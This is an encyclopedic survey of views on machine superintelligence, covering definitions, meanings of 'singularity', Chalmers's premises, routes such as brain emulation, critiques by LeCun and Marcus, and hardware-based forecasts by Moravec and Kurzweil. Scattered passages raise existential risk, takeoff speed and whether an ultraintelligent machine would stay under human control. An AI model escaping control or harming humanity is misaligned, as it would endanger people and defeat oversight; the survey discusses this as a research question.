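# Views of leading thinkers on machine superintelligence and its outcomes

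## Who the thinkers are and which questions divide them

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. Mathematicians began to write about it in the mid-twentieth century, and novelists, philosophers, computer scientists and company heads have since joined them. They disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine, when it might come, and whether people would survive its arrival or benefit from it. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use a handful of words to mean different things.

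### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His stricter 1998 definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A chess program therefore doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

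"Greatly exceeds" is still vague. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two possible meanings. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it thinks as a person does but much faster, and strongly superhuman if it thinks better in kind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

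Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but it has no settled definition. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give an AI system the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people, and count a combined score of 100% as AGI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions. One of its objections is that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so comparing AI with people is a poor way to measure generality.

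*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into four families, based on the number of tasks a system can do, whether its learning transfers to new tasks, a list of capabilities, or a single underlying mechanism. Under a definition based on the number of tasks, a system with enough narrow skills could nearly qualify without being what anyone had in mind. Because definitions differ, two forecast dates for AGI are not comparable until both forecasters have said what would count. There may also be no clear moment to forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the systems of 2025 to be narrower than an educated adult overall but far better at some tasks. If that unevenness lasts, a machine could be well past people in some subjects while still trailing them in others.

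An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Bostrom included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A permanent tyranny would therefore qualify even if billions of people lived under it, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", but added that this does not mean acceptable. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity has to die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, and Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

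Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could cover machines. If people died out and machines with rich lives of their own took their place, the outcome would be a catastrophe in the sense of human extinction, but arguably not on Bostrom's wording. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such successors our "mind children", so the question is not purely about wording.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

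*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological use of the word "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann was applying the word to technology by the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers have used the word for at least three separate claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he founded.

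The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the meaning *accelerating change*. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, and each decade of the century is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress, which matches his figure of about twenty thousand. (Smooth compounding gives nearer 15,000, but his argument does not depend on the difference.) This is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil acknowledged this, saying that growth would only look like a rupture,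 and only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a *prediction horizon*. To know where a chess computer will move, you must play at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a much greater intelligence would do with the world. Vinge described a point where people must discard their existing models, and he reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". He did not consider rapid progress alone enough. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he took the creation of superhuman minds to be the essence of the singularity.

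The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, drawing an analogy with nuclear fission, stated that an explosion requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the process dies away after ten improvements in all, including the first, while at 1.1 it grows until it meets a physical limit.

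The three claims support one another in their modest forms, as Yudkowsky observed, but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, for example, means predicting what happens beyond Vinge's horizon. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which an intelligence explosion rules out.

The word "singularity" still causes confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that it was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. This is close to Kurzweil's meaning. Someone who uses the word as Good's or Vinge's followers do could reject Altman's statement without disputing any fact about the state of AI.

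### The questions, in order

The questions come in a rough order, because most arise only if earlier ones are answered a certain way. The first is whether anyone can build a superintelligence at all. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle offered arguments against thinking machines, and Vinge granted that if they were right there might never be a singularity. If superintelligence is possible, the next questions are when it will come and how quickly machines would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition called takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff at length in blog posts that MIRI collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected very fast change in the end, but Yudkowsky expected it to come suddenly and in one place, while Hanson expected it to come more gradually and across the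 whole economy. The speed matters because it determines how much time people would have to notice a mistake and fix it.

Another question is whether the machine would share human aims. Good was optimistic on the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control, but he did not pursue the matter much further. Researchers now use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A further question is how likely disaster is. People often give a single number, their "P(doom)", but they mean different events and different periods by it. They can also reach the same number by different reasoning. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming and fairly sure it will be safe can give the same figure as someone who thinks it improbable but deadly.

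Thinkers disagree about what would count as success. Kurzweil looked forward to a world with no distinction between human and machine, though he knew that many commentators thought such a world would lose something vital. Finally, they disagree about what people should do, and an estimate of the risk does not settle that question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A reader who accepts the same probability but also cares about future generations could want a ban.

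Vinge and Kurzweil predicted similar dates for advanced AI but expected different outcomes. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls inside that window, though it is for human-level AI, which Vinge expected superhuman machines to follow shortly. Both men relied heavily on the steady improvement of computer hardware as evidence. Vinge expected the human era to end, and he wrote that physical extinction was one possibility and might not be the most frightening one. Kurzweil expected people to live as long as they wanted.

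What separates them is a view about who the new minds would be. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. For Kurzweil the technology would be part of us, and so there would be no second party to fear. (Vinge took the merging of people with computers seriously too, and thought it might be the easier road. He was just less confident about where it led.)

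### The people

The last column of the table lists each person's main posts and business interests, including past ones relevant to the subject. The table does not cover what each person believes.

| Person | Field | Main work | Employer or financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing (1912–1954) | Mathematics, computing | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) | University of Manchester |
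| I. J. Good (1916–2009) | Statistics, cryptography | Paper on the ultraintelligent machine (1965–66) | Trinity College, Oxford; Atlas Computer Laboratory |
| Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) | Mathematics, fiction | *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992); essay on the singularity (1993) | San Diego State University |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | *Mind Children* (1988) | Carnegie Mellon University; co-founder of the robotics firm Seegrid |
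| Ray Kurzweil | Invention, computing | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Google, from 2012; founder of several technology firms |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI theory | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025, with Nate Soares) | MIRI, a donor-funded nonprofit |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | *Superintelligence* (2014) | Macrostrategy Research Initiative, his own nonprofit; earlier Oxford |
| Robin Hanson | Economics | *The Age of Em* (2016) | George Mason University |
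| David Chalmers | Philosophy of mind | "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) | New York University |
| Toby Ord | Philosophy | *The Precipice* (2020) | Oxford's AI Governance Initiative |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | *Human Compatible* (2019) | University of California, Berkeley |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Machine learning | Training methods for neural networks | University of Toronto; Google until 2023 |
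| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Deep learning | Université de Montréal; LawZero, his own nonprofit |
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | Convolutional neural networks | New York University; co-founder of AMI Labs; earlier Meta |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | *Rebooting AI* (2019, with Ernest Davis) | New York University, emeritus; founded an AI firm that Uber bought |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer science | *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | Princeton University |
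| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | Training AI from human preferences (2017) | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Machine learning | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016, co-author) | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Business | Leadership of OpenAI through the release of ChatGPT (2022) | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | Neuroscience, AI | AlphaGo and AlphaFold | Co-founder of Google DeepMind |
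| Elon Musk | Business | Co-founding of OpenAI (2015) and xAI (2023) | Chief executive of SpaceXAI and Tesla |

Thinkers on different sides of the debate can have something to gain from it, so the last column does not separate interested parties from neutral ones. A company head gains if investors believe the technology is powerful, a nonprofit that works on AI risk gains if donors believe it is dangerous, and an author can sell books arguing either view. These interests are reasons to examine an argument more closely, but they do not determine whether it is sound.

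### From mathematicians to company heads

In 1951 Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if we could switch it off at strategic moments, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Science fiction was the other main source of the early debate, and *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's warning alongside a mention of HAL 9000, the famous malign computer in *2001*. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened his own paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. People who cite him for his warnings often leave that claim out. Vinge both taught mathematics and wrote science fiction novels.

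In the next generation, Moravec and Kurzweil wrote about minds leaving their biological bodies. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, took up the idea and organised around it, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Over the following years, he and other academic philosophers, including Chalmers and Ord, developed loose speculation into arguments with defined terms and numbered premises. The evidence was still indirect. In a 1998 paper, for instance, Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power from its number of neurons and synapses, then used the trend in chip speeds to predict when computers would match it.

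After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the centre of the debate moved to people who build AI systems or have spent their careers on the underlying methods. The shift was not a clean break, since Russell and Hassabis were involved well before then, and in 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, part of it for a centre under Bostrom. But Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to speak publicly about the danger, Bengio turned to safety research, and the heads of the leading companies started to publish their own forecasts. All of them can argue from the behaviour of working machines, which Good could not, but the company heads also sell those machines. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

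## Whether machines can surpass human minds, and by what route

Turing made one of the earliest careful arguments that machines could outthink people in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He set out to refute the claim that nobody can make a machine think for you. The best support for that claim was Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Any machine that proves theorems without error therefore cannot prove some truth that a mathematician can perhaps see. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes, and that these come with the ability to sometimes find an entirely new method. If a machine may also be wrong, Gödel's theorem does not show that it must fall short of a person. He proposed to build a machine that learned from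 experience and to educate it roughly like a child. He thought it would before long "outstrip our feeble powers".

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines, but this argument gives no reason to think that anyone can build the first one. He looked to the brain for that reason. Much of his paper develops a theory of how groups of neurons that fire together hold memories and meanings, and he expected the machine to use a large amount of artificial neural circuitry. He was guessing, but the leading AI companies now build neural networks.

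### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

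1. Before long, people will build AI, unless a "defeater" gets in the way.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, if no defeater prevents it.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. The philosopher Prinz (2013) concluded that nobody alive today will see AI++ unless medicine greatly extends our lives. But the centuries are an outer limit, and Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define his terms. The paper does define them, though its definitions depend on the assumption that intelligence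 is a single quantity on which people and machines can be compared.

One of Chalmers's two arguments for human-level AI starts from the brain. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would count as AI. It follows that there will be AI unless something prevents it. Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas object, for reasons tied to Gödel's theorem, that no computer can match the human mind. Chalmers answered that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that these processes are physical, so engineers might build devices that use them too. Searle objects that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers set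 this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, on which something non-physical helps to steer the brain and engineers cannot copy it. Chalmers found little evidence for that view but did not regard the matter as settled.

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. This is weaker than it looks because, as Chalmers conceded, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that we can't use our own existence to estimate how much, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet that had that luck, however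 rare it was.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Anyone who rejects the step from AI to AI+ has to believe that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what humans can build. Programs that beat every human player at chess and Go do not refute that belief, because those games are narrow, but they make a general barrier at the human level less plausible.

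The step from AI+ to AI++ in Chalmers's argument comes from Good. It relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. They are also central to the dispute over how fast a takeoff would be.

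A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build the machine. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was lack of motivation or active prevention. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the machine first. Because the argument allows for defeaters, it concerns what people and machines are able to do, and someone could accept every premise and still expect that superintelligence will never exist.

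### The routes

Bostrom's 2014 book described five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He saw the number of routes as a reason to think at least one would succeed. Progress has since been very uneven across them.

To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it in thin slices, use software to turn the images into a map of its neurons and their connections, and run the result on a powerful computer. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published such a map for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of how each connection behaves and how it changes with learning, so even the fly map is not yet an emulation.

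Biological enhancement has moved more slowly than its advocates hoped. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points, if geneticists could predict intelligence far better than they could then. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection using the genetic predictors then available would add about 2.5 points. Each round of selection also takes a human generation.

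Bostrom was doubtful about brain interfaces because implants carry medical risks and the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it. The advances since then have been medical. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Restoring a lost ability this way is remarkable, but it gives little sign that implants could make healthy people more intelligent.

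Kurzweil's merger of people with machines depends on brain-computer interfaces, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still expected people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud. Even if the engineering works, Chalmers doubted that an enhanced brain could keep pace for long, because biological tissue is slow. He expected that at some point either the enhancement would replace the biological core or wholly new systems would overtake the enhanced brain. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis similarly argues that a hybrid must either hold back its machine part or become almost entirely machine, with the human part doing a trivial share of the thinking. Kurzweil's view that the technology would be part of us is a claim about identity, and it gives no reason to expect people to reach superintelligence before separate machines do.

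Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build AGI, brings up de Garis's argument in *Superintelligence* (2015), his reply to Bostrom. He agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence is possible and that the human brain is nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter that physics allows. But he thinks Bostrom pictures superintelligence as a single agent that maximises a fixed reward. Goertzel prefers the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which many interacting agents reach higher levels of coordination without any goal set in advance. A growing child, for example, becomes interested in new things as well as getting better at pursuing old aims. On this view, the first superintelligence could be a "global brain", a network of people, specialised programs and early AGI systems, with no single program in charge.

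Bostrom also listed networks as a route to superintelligence, but he expected them mainly to help people do research faster. Goertzel thought the network itself might become the superintelligence, a possibility he called "worth reflecting on". Events so far fit his view only in part. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, which somewhat resembles a global brain, but a few large companies train the leading ones. Goertzel had already noticed large companies taking the lead in 2015, and he hoped open-source projects would draw the work away from them.

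AI itself has advanced much further than the other routes. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by the institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. In another test, ARC-AGI-3, players must work out how unfamiliar games operate, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize, which runs the test, put the best AI score at about 0.5% in spring 2026 and Astra's score at 62.7% that September. With OpenAI software that manages what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9%. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

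### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but he rejects the idea that large language models, which learn chiefly by predicting the next piece of text, will do it. On the *Big Technology* podcast in March 2025, he said there was "absolutely no way in hell" that scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* quotes the remark and reports that his view of language models has not changed.

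In talks from 2023 onwards he has argued that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of introducing an error that can't be corrected, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Recent results have badly weakened this argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Success on such long tasks is very hard to explain if errors are independent and irreversible. In practice a system can run its code, detect the failure and try something else.

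LeCun's argument from data has held up better. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reports his figures in *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which LeCun rounds to a total of 100 terabytes (the figures give about 115). So a small child has seen at least as much data as a leading model has read, and has learned from it how objects move and what causes what. But bytes are a poor measure of information, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Children born blind also grow up intelligent. The figures make it plausible that text is a poor way to learn physics, but they don't establish that a system trained on text could never reach human level.

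LeCun would instead build a system with a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would change. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One network turns the current scene into an abstract description. Another predicts the description of a later scene, given some action. Training compares this prediction with the description of the actual later scene rather than comparing pixels, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To plan, the system predicts the results of several sequences of actions and chooses the sequence that best meets its objective.

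Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta tried a version of this in 2025. They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robots. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. This was evidence that the method works, though at a scale far below human level. LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the method at AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers his case that language models are a dead end.

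His central claim is now hard to test because the leading systems are no longer just larger text predictors. Developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them run programs. The results in mathematics are strong evidence against him if all of this counts as scaling, but if it counts as a change of method, he can say that scaling alone was not enough. Either way, the claim that systems built around language models cannot reason or plan at length is no longer credible. LeCun's claim about the physical world still stands, since neither proving theorems nor writing code requires a machine to handle objects.

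### Marcus, Mitchell and Brooks

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In one experiment he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it returned 1110. A person who sees the same examples infers that the output equals the input. The network had learned about each digit separately and had no general rule to apply to a final 1. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) Marcus recommended hybrid systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning, stored knowledge and models of the world.

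The results in mathematics support Marcus's advice to build hybrid systems better than his pessimism about neural networks. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a conventional program check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A neural network that proposes proofs and a symbolic program that checks them make a hybrid of roughly the kind Marcus wanted. But the network found the proofs, and he had expected networks to do badly at abstract reasoning. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that the software around a network matters a great deal, although that software managed the model's memory, which is not symbolic reasoning.

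Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is concerned about what people infer from AI's successes. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she described several fallacies, including the belief that progress on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, and the habit of naming programs after the human abilities their makers hope they will have. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues examined this concern by giving AI models puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids, and asking them to state the rule as well as produce the answer. Some models matched human accuracy when they received the grids as text, but they relied more often than people did on surface patterns that happened to give the right answer.

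Those models date from 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 is harder to pass by such shortcuts because the player has to act, watch what changes and revise its guesses. Astra's score on it weakens any claim that current systems cannot cope with novelty, but does not show whether they form the same concepts as people, which was Mitchell's question. The answer may not matter to someone interested only in whether machines can surpass human performance, for the reason Chalmers gave in reply to Searle, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how a system will behave in conditions that no test covered.

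The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that intelligence depends on the body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than language or expert reasoning, and he inferred that perception and movement were the hard part. He has also warned that when a machine performs well, people assume it has the competence of a human who performed the same way. In a 2025 essay he argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching videos, because a human hand has some 17,000 touch sensors and video records none of what they detect. This is also a problem for LeCun, whose data are mostly visual. The 2026 results in mathematics, coding and on-screen games do not address it. On most definitions, though, a clumsy machine would still be superintelligent if it outperformed people at all the work that can be done through a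 computer. Brooks's argument applies more to what such a machine could do by itself than to how well it could think.

### Whether intelligence is ever general

In December 2025 LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. As evidence, he noted that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet have invented chess and built aircraft.

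LeCun answered by calculating that the brain can carry out only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and the number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 raised to that number. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) configurations, which is far fewer. The arithmetic is right, but the same argument applies to every physical system. A superintelligence with a billion times the storage could also carry out only a vanishingly small share of the tasks, and almost all those it missed would be random sortings of no use to anyone. LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary. He objected to calling human-level intelligence "general", and that narrow objection is defensible.

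The possibility of superintelligence does not depend on settling what "intelligence" means. Chalmers restated his argument without any notion of general intelligence. The new version requires only that systems with more of some ability, which he called G, can create systems with even more of it, and that G is linked to the abilities people care about. He suggested programming as an example of G. He thought G was more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness, and he counted a lack of such links among the main obstacles to his conclusion.

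Machines have recently become much better at programming, so the link can now be studied. In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In these cases the agents were much better at programming than at research, though the evidence is limited to two cases and a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

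## Dated predictions and how they have fared

Forecasters have mostly based their dates for when machines might surpass people on the price of computing, trends in what AI systems can do, or their own sense of the field. Forecasts based on computing prices have the longest record, so their successes and failures are the easiest to check.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the price of computing

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times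 as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec then asked when a machine that fast would cost $1,000, and predicted the 2020s. He chose that price because he didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars for work that an ordinary person could do. By his count, a personal computer in 1997 ran a little over 100 million instructions per second, about a millionth of the target. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, the pace of the late 1990s, or until 2027 at one every eighteen months.

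Moravec's earlier dates had already passed. His 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate of the brain's power had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. He had also at first imagined a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, but later assumed that researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. A date based on hardware therefore depends partly on a guess about how much someone will spend. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange of comments on the paper, Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If it did, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since given a few researchers something like supercomputers,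 and a $1,000 computer turned out to be a poor guide to the hardware they would use.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power from its connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He then plotted the price of computing for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The computing power a dollar bought had doubled every three years at first, then every two, and by 2000 every year. He argued that the growth rate itself keeps rising because better computers help engineers design the next ones and spending on computers also grows.

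An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the curve that he fitted. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000. For 2023 it gives 10¹⁶, which was by then Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. He knew that hardware was not enough. He expected researchers to learn the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans, and he predicted human-level AI for 2029 to allow time to develop the software.

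AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much. Each year's new machines would then provide at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil placed the singularity there. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objects that there is no reason in the argument to choose a billion, and that it is hard to see why machines equal to all of humanity would not transform the world in the 2030s. The appendix also has $1,000 buying 10²⁶ around 2049, four years after 2045.

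Moravec's hardware forecast came close. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 83 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second. Per $1,000, that is about half of Moravec's target. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of nearly 200. The low-precision arithmetic common in neural networks narrows that gap but does not close it. Kurzweil assumed that growth would keep accelerating, but growth did not accelerate as he expected. The neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber used a slower rate of tenfold every five years, which, from Kurzweil's starting point, reaches 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2033.

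Kurzweil has kept his dates for human-level AI and the singularity. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, written when his 2024 book came out, reports that he still expects human-level AI by 2029. His date for the singularity is still 2045, but the predicted increase in intelligence is now a thousand times smaller. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, whereas the publisher of the 2024 book promises a millionfold increase.

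### What became of the older dates

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge's predicted period, 2005 to 2030, has not ended, and people may disagree about whether he was right because today's machines are so uneven in ability.

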